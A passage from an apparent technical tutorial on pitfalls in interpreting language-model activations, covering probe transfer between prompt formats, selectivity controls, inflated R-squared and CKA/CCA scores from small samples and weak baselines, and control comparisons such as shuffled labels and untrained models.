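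Sometimes a probe fails in a new condition because its direction is wrong there, and changing the threshold does not help. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), typing errors lowered a probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 1%, and recalibrating the threshold did not recover the loss. The errors had both shifted and rotated the activations near the misspelt words.

### Transfer between prompt formats

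Published experiments usually train on the simpler prompt and test on the fuller one. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B using plain true and false statements, then applied the probes unchanged to questions with proposed answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The probes ranked right answers above wrong ones, and generally did so better with five worked examples in the prompt than with none. Making three of the five examples wrong had almost no effect. The probabilities the probes assigned did not reliably become more accurate with examples.

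Surprisingly, these transferred probes generally had a higher AUROC than linear probes trained on MMLU itself. Retraining could in principle have produced the same weights, so the information was in the activations and training on MMLU missed it. One possible reason is that the model hasn't learned the answers to many exam questions, so the correct answers are noisy labels for what it represents as true. A poor retrained probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, particularly when the labels concern facts the model may not have learned.

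The same researchers also tested the probe with a fixed threshold for accepting answers. They sampled answers to trivia questions with 20 demonstrations in the prompt, and 55.3% were correct. Of the sampled answers, 80.3% passed the threshold, and 64.1% of those were correct. The threshold therefore kept about 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold might have done better.

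Poulis and colleagues found less consistent transfer when they added an instruction. They compared a bare statement with a prompt that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, probes trained separately on the two prompts were almost perpendicular. When they tested the bare-statement probes on the instructed prompt, AUROC dropped sharply at some layers for simple facts and their negations. The loss was consistently large for statements that involved counting cities, and milder for arithmetic. Recentring could not have repaired any of these losses, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

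Nearly perpendicular probes transferred at other layers, which is possible because a model can represent the same property more than once. If two coordinates are both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, a probe that uses only the first is perpendicular to a probe that uses only the second, and both classify every statement correctly. The angle between two probes is therefore a poor substitute for testing a probe from one condition on the other.

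Poulis and colleagues also tested which part of the instruction changed the directions. Changing the last token from a colon to a full stop made little difference. Removing the word "Answer" while keeping the question brought the directions close to those for bare statements. Putting a nonsense sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the directions, though less than a real instruction did. Much of the effect therefore seems to depend on the cue to reply. Prompts being compared should share this cue as well as their last token, or the probe may fail for a reason unrelated to how the model does the task.

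In other results, too, how well probes transfer varies with the kind of change. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that shortening the prompt lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 11.1 points on average across six trivia datasets. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained a separate probe for five hidden concepts at each of four layers, and found that the probes transferred across four ways of prompting and two fine-tuning protocols. The researchers had fine-tuned the model to hold the concept, which probably made the signal unusually strong.

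Beating chance is a low bar for any of these tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes trained on one reasoning task beat chance on another for 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, but the average AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.65 when the tasks were of different types.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by recognising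 each word and memorising its tag.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the neural network could have scored nearly as well by memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy at 97.2%. Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer relied more on the word's identity.

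In comparisons between prompts, the same queries appear in both conditions, so a probe may transfer by identifying individual queries. Suppose a researcher trains the Asia probe on few-shot activations for 200 countries and tests it on bare-query activations for the same 200. The probe may label Japan correctly just by identifying the country's name. A control would assign countries to "Asia" at random and repeat the transfer. If the random labels transfer almost as well as the real ones, the result shows that the model represents each country's name similarly under both prompts, but it shows little about continents. Testing on held-out countries removes this problem, because a held-out country's random label can't be predicted from the labels of the training countries.

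*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Success also depends on how easily the activations reveal which word is present. The paper tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

### Probing for the steps of an algorithm

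Probes can also look for intermediate results, which brings them closer to claim 5, that the model carries out the same steps. An early example is Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*. They trained small transformers on linear regression problems. Each prompt contained example inputs X and outputs Y generated by hidden weights, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. Its predictions closely matched those of ordinary least squares, which estimates the weights as

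w = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

To see how the model reached its answers, the researchers froze it and trained probes to recover two quantities, XᵀY and w. Both were hard to recover at the input but became readable deeper in the network, XᵀY at around layer 7 and w at around layer 12. This order is expected if the model computes w from XᵀY. As a control, the researchers trained a model on problems that all had the same weights, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes recovered XᵀY much less accurately from that model.

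These results make it more plausible that the model solves a regression problem internally, but they don't identify the algorithm. Gradient descent also uses XᵀY, since its first step from zero weights is a multiple of XᵀY. Neural-network probes outperformed linear ones, so the model did not store the quantities in the linear form used in the researchers' theoretical constructions. A nonlinear probe might also do part of the calculation itself. The researchers did not alter either quantity to see whether the prediction changed, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

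### Why readable information can go unused

A probe can use any direction in the activations, but the model's later layers have fixed weights and respond only to some directions. For a choice between "positive" and "negative", the relevant direction after the last layer is the difference between the unembedding rows for those two words. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) prove that the model's accuracy on such a task can't exceed the accuracy of the best linear separation of its final activations. The model reaches this limit if the separating direction matches the difference between the two rows and no other word scores higher.

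In experiments on Llama-2-70B, researchers trained separate probes on activations from bare queries and from prompts with eight demonstrations. The probes separated the classes almost equally well, even though the model's accuracy differed by about 80 percentage points between the two conditions. Comparing only these probes would therefore make the conditions look nearly identical. Part of the accuracy gap arises because a bare query doesn't specify which label words the model should use, whereas a probe's training labels define the classes.

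The researchers then disabled the heads that copy labels from the demonstrations. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 2.5%, while the classes remained about as separable as before. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 79.1%. The activations still contained the class information, but no longer in the direction that determines the answer. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) found the same sequence on three datasets. The classes become separable in the early and middle layers and align with the answer words only in the last layers.

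More processing can also make a model's answers worse while barely changing the probe's performance. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), switching on a model's "thinking" mode reduced accuracy on ordinary problems from 29.1% to 12.8%, while the probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.004.

Training can narrow the gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own, even when the probe barely improves. Rubin and colleagues followed OLMo 3 32B through training, using checkpoints its developers had published. Early on, a probe at layer 24 identified the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance when asked. By the end, the probe's accuracy had risen only to 99.1%, but the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. The probe was trained on 288 labelled trials, whereas the model's prompt contained no labelled examples.

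## High scores that come from the sample or the metric

A probe that separates two equally common classes has a chance accuracy of 50%, so anyone can see that 55% is poor. The fit score of a map has no such fixed reference point. Its usual form is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / (squared error of a baseline),

where both errors are sums over all items and all dimensions. The score is 1 for a map that makes no errors and 0 for a map that does no better than the baseline. It can be high because the map has enough freedom to fit any set of items that small, because the baseline is weak, or because a handful of dimensions supply most of the squared error.

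### Too few items

Suppose the activations under A contain no information about those under B. Least squares still finds a relation on the training items. To see how strong it looks, take one dimension of B and its values for n items. After subtracting their average, these values form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Regression on p predictors projects the vector onto the p-dimensional subspace that the predictors span. A subspace that has nothing to do with the vector captures, on average, a share p/(n − 1) of its squared length, so

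expected training R² = p/(n − 1).

With 100 unrelated predictors and 201 items, this is 0.5. With 200 predictors it is 1, whatever the activations are.

Testing on held-out items reveals this kind of fit. For normally distributed predictors, the expected error on new items is (n − 2)/(n − p − 2) times the error of always predicting the training average. With 100 predictors and 201 training items, the factor is 199/99, or about 2, so a training score of 0.5 becomes a held-out score of about −1. A strong enough ridge penalty would bring the held-out score close to 0.

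Held-out testing doesn't rule out memorisation if test items are near-copies of training items. A list of countries might contain both "Czechia" and "Czech Republic", with similar activations for the two names. A flexible map can memorise the pair a(x), b(x) for one name and reproduce it for the other. If 40% of the test items have such a copy in the training set, and the map predicts the rest no better than the average does, the held-out R² is about 0.4 even though A and B are unrelated. Putting all versions of an item on the same side of the split prevents this.

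Picking the best layer also raises the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected highest of M chance scores can exceed their average by an amount that grows with √(log M). If 32 layers had independent chance scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would be about 0.10 above the average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real effect is usually smaller.

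Similarity scores such as CKA and CCA need even more care, because researchers usually compute them on all the items at once. Gröger and colleagues show that the CKA of unrelated activations is above 0 and grows with the ratio of dimensions to items. If both sets have d dimensions with equal variance, the chance level for n items is roughly d/(n + d). For 200 items in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.95. A pair with a true CKA of 0.25 would score about 0.97 on the same sample, barely above an unrelated pair. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than the model has dimensions, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the chance level depends on this smaller "effective dimension". With an effective dimension of 50, the chance level for 200 items would be about 0.2.

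CCA has more freedom than regression because it chooses directions on both sides. When there are fewer items than dimensions, it can find infinitely many pairs of directions with a correlation of 1 (*High-Dimension, Low Sample Size Asymptotics of Canonical Correlation Analysis*, 2016). A variant, SVCCA, keeps only the main directions of each set. If it uses k directions on each side and the two sets are unrelated, the expected mean squared correlation is k/(n − 1), the same formula as for regression. Correlations from analyses with different numbers of variables are therefore not comparable, as the tutorial *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018) also notes. Results can also be unstable when the number of dimensions is close to the number of items. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) excludes SVCCA from its comparisons because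 results changed between random batches and the computation sometimes failed.

### The choice of baseline

The natural baseline for testing whether A helps predict B is B's average, the best prediction that ignores A. Cheng and Kriegeskorte instead measure how much of the change between two prompts a map explains, so their baseline prediction is a(x) unchanged. Both baselines are legitimate, but they can give very different scores for the same map.

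Let A and B be unrelated one-dimensional activations, each with variance 1, and let B's average be 3 higher. Using A unchanged to predict B gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 + 3² = 11. A shift corrects the difference in averages and lowers the error to 2, which is a reduction of 9/11, so it scores 0.82. An affine map can do better by setting its slope to zero and always predicting B's average, which gives an error of 1 and a score of 10/11, or 0.91. If the score instead compares the error with B's variance, the shift scores −1 and the affine map scores 0, as they should for unrelated activations.

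The same effect appears in the earlier four-point example, where A and B really are related. Using A unchanged to predict B gave an error of 50, while predicting B's average gave an error of 10.

| Prediction | Error | R² against A unchanged | R² against B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's average for every query | 10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Shift | 14 | 0.72 | −0.4 |
| Shift, rotation and scale | 1 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
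| Affine | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The shift's 0.72 looks respectable until one notices that ignoring A altogether scores 0.80. To convert between the two scales, let r be the error of using A unchanged divided by the error of predicting B's average. Then

1 − R²(average) = r · (1 − R²(unchanged)).

In the unrelated example r is 11, so A contributes something only if the map scores above 0.91 on the "unchanged" scale. Readers can make this conversion if a paper reports r.

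The opposite happens when the prompts barely change the activations. If b(x) is a(x) plus noise with 1% of the variance, using A unchanged scores 0.99 when the baseline is the average and, by definition, 0 when the baseline is A unchanged. So a map can score low on the "unchanged" scale even when the activations are nearly identical.

The baseline average should come from the training items. The average of the test items uses information that wasn't available when the map was fitted, and with only ten test items it lowers the baseline error by about a tenth. A baseline of zero is much worse, and some regression software, including R's lm function, uses it when the model has no constant term. If B has an average of 3 and a variance of 1, its mean square is 10, so always predicting 3 scores 0.9 against a baseline of zero.

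Pooling several tasks creates a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose that along one dimension the average activation is 3 for capitals and −3 for currencies, with a variance of 1 within each task. With equal numbers of queries, the total variance is 10. A map that predicts the task's average for every country has a mean squared error of 1 and scores 0.9, even though it captures no differences between countries. Using each task's average as the baseline reduces that score to 0.

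### A few very large dimensions

The usual R² adds up squared errors over all dimensions before dividing. This makes it a weighted average of the scores for the separate dimensions,

pooled R² = Σ vⱼR²ⱼ / Σ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the variance of dimension j. Suppose one dimension has variance 10,000 and 99 others have variance 1. A map that predicts the first perfectly and the rest no better than their averages scores 10,000/10,099, or 0.99. The plain average over dimensions is 0.01. If the large dimension carries, say, the length of the country's name and the small ones carry everything about the task, the pooled score is close to perfect while the map has missed the whole task.

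SVCCA can hide the same failure. *SVCCA* (2017) keeps only the directions that explain 99% of the variance. This is meant to remove noise, because ordinary CCA can't distinguish 150 extra directions of noise from 150 extra directions of useful information. In the example above, the first dimension alone passes the 99% threshold, so SVCCA would discard the other 99 dimensions and report a correlation of 1.

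The plain average over dimensions gives a dimension of pure noise the same weight as any other, so it can be low even when the map predicts everything that matters. It also depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating the condition-B activations can change it, while the pooled score stays the same. Both scores are therefore worth reporting. If they differ widely, the researcher can refit without the largest directions, or score the map along a direction known to affect the output, such as the difference between the unembedding rows for two possible answers.

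### Nine numbers and an unknown number of components

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared activations for the numbers 1 to 9 across tasks such as counting, comparison, arithmetic and naming the next number. They wrote five sentences for each task, such as "I have a total of 3 apples", and recorded activations at the number's token, mostly from three quarters of the way through the model. They conclude that activations for different tasks occupy different subspaces, but that linear maps can largely transform one task's activations into another's.

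Part of the evidence is a Procrustes analysis, in which the average disparity (the squared error after the best shift, rotation and uniform scaling) was about 0.010. Shuffling the numbers raised it to between 0.077 and 0.273. By default, the researchers averaged the activations for each number, leaving nine points per task. After centring, these points span at most eight dimensions, and a rotation in thousands of dimensions can align them fairly well by chance. If all nine were equally far apart, some rotation would match them perfectly in any order. Under the usual normalisation, where disparity is the unexplained share of the variation, the shuffled numbers still had an R² of 0.73 to 0.92.

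An R² of 0.99 for the true pairing is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but the true pairing still left only about an eighth of the error left by the best shuffle. This is good evidence that the numbers are arranged similarly across tasks. It is weaker evidence about how the model does the tasks, because the same number appears at the recorded token in every case.

The claim about linear maps between subspaces depends on two other measurements, which Hu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math, a model Alibaba trained further on mathematical text. *Subspace overlap*, the share of one task's variance that lies along the main directions of another, was mostly below 0.2, though it reached 0.36 to 0.42 between naming the next number and naming the previous one. The mean SVCCA correlation was typically 0.80 to 0.90. They interpret this combination to mean that the tasks share a structure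 but place it in different directions. However, unrelated activations also produce low overlap and high canonical correlations when there are too few items.

For these two measurements the researchers used the individual activations instead of the averages. Five sentences and nine numbers imply 45 items per task. The number of components was the average needed to explain 95% of a task's variance, but the paper doesn't state what it was. The chance level depends heavily on it. If the components of two tasks were unrelated and the 45 items independent, the expected correlations would be roughly as follows:

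| Components per task (k) | Mean squared correlation, k/44 | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 35 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

A mean correlation of 0.80 to 0.90 would be far above chance with 10 components, but would be expected by chance with 32 to 38. Hu and colleagues report no shuffled or held-out result that would show which case applies to their correlations.

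Even with few components, high correlations can be misleading, because the 45 items are not independent. Suppose each activation were the sum of one contribution from the sentence and one from the number. The activations would then vary in at most 4 + 8 = 12 dimensions. If both tasks used all 12 and the analysis kept them, every canonical correlation would be exactly 1, because CCA could pick out any contrast between numbers, or between sentences, in both tasks. The correlations would still be 1 if 3 and 8 were exchanged throughout one task, although the chance level given by the formula k/44 is only 0.27.

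The correlations were lower for sentences about whether a number is odd or prime, which suggests that the scores are not purely an artefact. The analysis used the same number of components for every task, so the simple chance level was also the same, and the difference must come from the activations. Hu and colleagues suggest that these tasks involve extra, possibly nonlinear, structure. The activations for these sentences may also spread their variance over directions differently from the others.

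### A linear pathway from 96 pairs

Similar questions arise when researchers compare trained versions of a model instead of prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies training that makes a model respond to a misleading prompt as it would to a clean one. The misleading prompt might add that the user believes a wrong answer. Three of the methods train the model to match its internals across the two prompts, one using the residual stream, one the MLP's internal activations and one the attention pattern. A fourth trains the model on its own answers to the clean prompts. The researchers claim that the three internal methods "share a single linear pathway".

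The researchers measured how much training had changed the attention output and the MLP output at layer 13 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, then used ridge regression to predict the MLP change from the attention change. They had 96 pairs of changes, from 32 prompts and three trained models, and describe the pooled fit as strongly linear. As a control, they fitted the same kind of map to a model with ordinary fine-tuning and no consistency objective, which gave an R² of 0.20. They mention no held-out split.

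Each change is a vector of 2,560 numbers, and 96 centred vectors span at most 95 dimensions. Without a penalty, regression would normally fit them exactly, and the control as well. The control's low score shows that the penalty prevented this, so overfitting alone can't explain the gap. The size of the changes might, however. Suppose b = βa exactly, in one dimension, and let K be the sum of the squared a values. Ridge regression then has a training score of

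R² = 1 − (λ/(K + λ))².

The score is 0.99 when K is ten times λ but 0.17 when K is a tenth of λ, although the relation is perfectly linear in both cases. K grows with the square of the changes, so making them ten times smaller produces this drop. Ordinary fine-tuning may well change activations on these prompts less than training that targets them directly. The researchers also fitted the control separately, so it probably had only 32 pairs, which would reduce K further. Rescaling the changes to the same size before fitting, or choosing λ separately for each model on held-out prompts, would remove this explanation.

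The linear relation could also come from the MLP itself. For at least two of the internal methods, training changed only the attention weights, so the MLP at layer 13 did not change. A regular relation between changes in attention output and changes in MLP output may therefore partly reflect how this fixed MLP responds to its input, regardless of what the model learned.

A held-out test should also hold out whole prompts, because each prompt appears three times, once for each trained model. If a researcher set aside a random fifth of the 96 pairs, about 97% of the test pairs would share a prompt with at least one training pair.

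For the model trained on answers, the fit had a high pooled R² but a lower R² when averaged over dimensions, so the choice of average matters. Gautam and colleagues interpret the gap as a noisier connection along the same pathway. It could equally mean that the relation holds in a few large dimensions and is weak in most others.

Other measurements in the paper support a narrower claim better than the regression does, namely that the three internal methods seem to push the model in a similar direction at layer 13. The average changes they produced had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output, compared with around 0.02 for random directions in 2,560 dimensions. These figures don't involve a fitted map that could inflate them. The change from training on answers was nearly perpendicular to the other three. The researchers also patched a residual-stream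 activation at layer 26 from one of the trained models into the original. On prompts where only the trained model had resisted the user's wrong suggestion, this recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. This result is evidence about which activations can change the answer, and it doesn't depend on the relation between attention and MLP outputs being linear.

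## Control comparisons a fit has to beat

Even a held-out R-squared with a sensible baseline can be high for reasons unrelated to a shared mechanism. Suppose condition A is the instruction to name a capital, condition B is the five demonstrations, and a map from A to B scores 0.8 on held-out countries. Both prompts contain the country's name, and that alone might produce the score. A control repeats the analysis without the supposed shared mechanism but keeps the rival explanation, in this case the shared name. If the control also scores 0.8, the original score is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

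| Control | Rival explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | the map could fit any pairing of this many items | both prompts contain the same query |
| Map fitted on another task | the change of prompt affects every task alike | the map transfers the answers or topic of this task |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | any text before the query would give the same fit | the format, topic and answer words of the demonstrations |
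| Demonstrations with shuffled labels | the format, topic and answer words are enough | different components compute the same answer |
| Input embedding as predictor | the identity of the query word is enough | the model processes the query similarly under any prompt |
| Untrained model | the architecture alone produces the fit | training produced the similarity, but not through a shared mechanism |

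### Shuffled pairs and maps from other tasks

To shuffle the pairs, a researcher keeps the condition-A activations in order and permutes those from condition B, so that Japan under the instruction might go with Chile under the demonstrations. The researcher then refits the map, chooses the penalty again and scores the result in the same way as before. After K shuffles, Gröger and colleagues compute

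p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true pairing) / (K + 1).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. A small p-value shows that the pairing matters but not how much, so they also rescale the score, setting a high percentile of the shuffled scores to 0 and keeping 1 as the maximum. If that percentile is 0.6, a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.5.

A researcher who reports only the best layer also has to select the best layer in the shuffled control. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies one permutation to all layers and then picks the best layer the same way it does for the real data.

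Shuffling must also stay within any groups in the data. In the earlier example that pooled capitals with currencies, a map that predicted only each task's average scored 0.9. Shuffling across both tasks would erase the difference between the task averages and lower the score to about 0, so the real map would appear to have captured something about individual countries. Shuffling within each task would leave the score at 0.9, showing that it didn't depend on matching individual countries.

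Beating shuffled pairs is a weak result when comparing prompts, because both prompts in a true pair contain the same country, while those in a shuffled pair usually don't. Almost any model that represents the country at all should pass this control.

Another control is to fit the map on a different task. The researcher fits one map from activations under the instruction to activations under the demonstrations using currency queries, fits a second using the same number of capital queries, and tests both on held-out capital queries. If the two maps score the same, the fit does not provide evidence specific to how the model names capitals.

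Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a similar test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One prompt asked for the topic of a text and the other for its emotion or writing style. Maps fitted on one collection of texts still explained a substantial part of the change on the other. Transfer was weaker from the emotional stories to the writing-style texts, mainly because the mean shift explained much less in the deeper layers. A map can therefore fail on a new task just because the average change differs. Re-estimating ā and b̄ on the new task while keeping W distinguishes this failure from a failure of W.

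### Replacing the text around the query

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also used prompts unrelated to the text. In condition A, a short story might follow the question "What is the capital of France?", while in condition B the question was what emotion the story expressed. Of the classes of map, the shift added most to the explained variance, followed by general linear mixing and then rotation with scaling. This ranking was the same as for pairs in which both questions were about the story.

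They take this as a sign that the ranking does not depend on the choice of prompt pairs. But naming a capital and judging an emotion presumably require different steps, so getting the same ranking for both may not indicate a shared mechanism. The fits could also differ in quality despite having the same ranking, so a researcher would still have to compare the scores.

To test demonstrations in the same way, the researcher replaces them with irrelevant text and fits a map from the instruction to the new condition. The text should match the demonstrations in length, since length changes the position of the query and the number of tokens that attention heads can read. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways to build uninformative replacements for an instruction, and the same recipes work for demonstrations:

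- sample tokens one at a time so that each is about as probable, given the ones before it, as the corresponding token in the original
- take passages of similar length and probability from a corpus (they used Wikipedia text)
- use specifications of other tasks, again matched for length and probability.

They used these texts to find attention heads, not to test maps, and the choice of text made little difference to which heads ranked highest. The choice may matter more for a map, because random tokens are unlike anything the model normally reads, whereas another task's instruction makes the model do something else. R-squared also has a different denominator in each condition because the activations being predicted are different, so the raw errors and variances should be reported with the scores.

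Demonstrations with shuffled labels are a closer match, because they keep the inputs, the format and the answer words:

`England: Santiago; Korea: Paris; Chile: Cairo; France: London; Egypt: Seoul; Japan:`

If the map predicts activations from demonstrations with shuffled capitals as well as it predicts those from correct demonstrations, the correct pairing of countries and capitals contributed nothing to the fit. A random shuffle leaves one label in place on average, so an order that moves every label is better. In a task with two equally common labels, a random shuffle leaves about half the demonstrations correctly labeled.

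The model may still answer "Tokyo" to a control prompt with wrong labels, since every label is a capital. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* discusses earlier evidence that in-context learning still works with wrong labels. If accuracy stays high, the control hasn't removed the mechanism, and an equally good fit doesn't count against the original claim. Researchers therefore need to report the model's accuracy on the control prompts.

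### Embeddings and untrained models

The input embedding is the vector that the model assigns to a token before the first layer. As a control, the researcher predicts b(x) from the embedding of "Japan", averaging over tokens if a country's name has several. The researcher has to tune the penalty separately for this control, since embeddings and later activations can differ greatly in size. If the embedding scores 0.75 and the activation under the instruction scores 0.8, the embedding provides almost all of the fit without any processing of the instruction.

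a(x) can predict b(x) better than the embedding does even if the prompts don't share a way of naming capitals. For example, the model may compute that Japan is an Asian country regardless of the prompt, which would make a(x) the better predictor. The irrelevant-text control is better at detecting this.

The last control replaces the trained model with one that has the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis at the time didn't correct for the number of tests, so it found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. A probe on its activations for 300 film-review sentences predicted better than chance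 whether each sentence was positive. Activations from random layers still carry information about the words in a review, so a probe can learn which words go with which label.

A linear map may predict the activation under one prompt from the activation under another even in an untrained transformer, which can't name any capital. In such a model, the colon after "Japan" usually attends to all earlier tokens about equally, so it receives some of the vector for "Japan" under both prompts.

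*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes milder versions of this control, such as randomising one block of layers or using a checkpoint from early in training. Another option is to randomise everything except the embeddings, which tests whether trained word vectors are enough to produce the result. For probes, comparison with a random network, which the paper calls a low bar, removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

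### Demonstrations as implicit fine-tuning

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposed that in-context learning is a form of implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training, in which gradient descent adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on examples. Under this hypothesis, demonstrations have a similar effect without changing the weights. Results from an untrained model changed how this prominent hypothesis was interpreted.

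Their argument begins with algebra. Suppose a linear layer has initial weights W₀, and gradient descent trains it on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. Its output for a new input x is then

W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x),

where eᵢ is the error signal for example i, multiplied by the negative learning rate. An attention head computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each demonstration token, and a query vector q from the current token. Without the softmax and scaling that real attention uses, its output is

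W_zero·q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q),

where W_zero·q is the output without demonstrations. The two expressions have the same form, so the demonstrations act like an update to the weights. But the algebra doesn't make vᵢ an error signal. Dai and colleagues treat it as one by analogy, and the second expression would look the same if the head were doing something unrelated to reducing errors.

They therefore looked for evidence in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. They compared three settings: a zero-shot prompt with only the query in its template, the same query after up to 32 demonstrations, and the zero-shot prompt again after fine-tuning on those demonstrations. Fine-tuning changed only the weights that produce keys and values, and used each example once in the same order. At every layer, they recorded the attention output h at the last token, normalised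 it to length 1 and calculated

similarity = cosine of (h_demos − h_zero) and (h_tuned − h_zero).

The average similarity was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, compared with about 0 for random updates. Fine-tuning also made attention weights more similar to those under demonstrations, and demonstrations corrected more than 85% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected. Dai and colleagues concluded that it was reasonable to understand in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

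The share of items corrected by fine-tuning that the model also gets right with demonstrations needs to be compared with its accuracy on all items with demonstrations. On the film-review dataset SST2, the smaller model with demonstrations answered 91.8% of the corrected items and 92.7% of all items correctly, so the overlap there is no evidence that demonstrations and fine-tuning have similar effects. On some other datasets, the overlap did exceed overall accuracy.

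### How normalising creates similarity

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the similarity measure. Let z be the zero-shot attention output, and let r and r′ be two random updates, each √3 times as long as z. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to z. Three dimensions are enough to show the calculation:

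z = (1, 0, 0), r = (0, √3, 0), r′ = (0, 0, √3).

1. The updated outputs are z + r = (1, √3, 0) and z + r′ = (1, 0, √3). Both have length √(1 + 3) = 2.
2. Normalising divides them by 2, which gives (1/2, √3/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, √3/2). The zero-shot output already has length 1.
3. Subtracting z gives (−1/2, √3/2, 0) and (−1/2, 0, √3/2).
4. Both differences have length 1 and their dot product is 1/4, so their cosine is 1/4.

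Without normalising, subtracting z from the two updated outputs would leave the random updates r and r′, which have a cosine of 0. Normalising shrinks the z component of each updated output, so subtracting the full z leaves the same negative multiple of z in both differences and makes them similar. If c is the cosine between z and each updated output, this similarity is (1 − c)/2, which grows with the length of the updates. Random updates about 1.24 times as long as z would produce the 0.186 that Dai and colleagues found for the smaller model.

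Their random baseline, which they describe as the similarity between the demonstrations' update and a randomly generated one, didn't reveal this. A vector generated directly doesn't contain the negative remainder of z, so its similarity is near 0 even when the remainder inflates the real comparison.

When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model, the average similarity was 0.187 with normalising and 0.102 without. They also corrected the measure for attention weights, so that it compared changes from the zero-shot state instead of the weights themselves. They then ran both corrected measures on untrained models:

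| Dataset | Attention outputs: trained | Untrained | Attention weights: trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of the five datasets, and the averages were almost identical (0.088 untrained, 0.086 trained). An untrained model can't learn from demonstrations, so this similarity can't be evidence that a model learns from them by gradient descent. The similarity may arise because demonstrations and fine-tuning expose the model to the same text. For attention weights, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, so training does seem to add some similarity, though most of the increase comes from SST5.

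### What remains of the hypothesis

Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model processes demonstrations, each layer's output depends only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning, a layer's update also depends on later layers because the error is propagated back from the final output. They call the restriction on in-context learning "layer causality" and designed a version of gradient descent that satisfies it. This version uses the model's unembedding matrix to predict the next token from each layer's output, and updates only that layer's weights based on the error.

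The new procedure raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of changes in attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336. Both scores dropped on one dataset, the news-classification set AGNews. The new procedure also made larger updates, and Deutch and colleagues say they couldn't rule out that this or another side effect caused the improvement. Their untrained control used ordinary fine-tuning, so the new procedure still needs an untrained control of its own.

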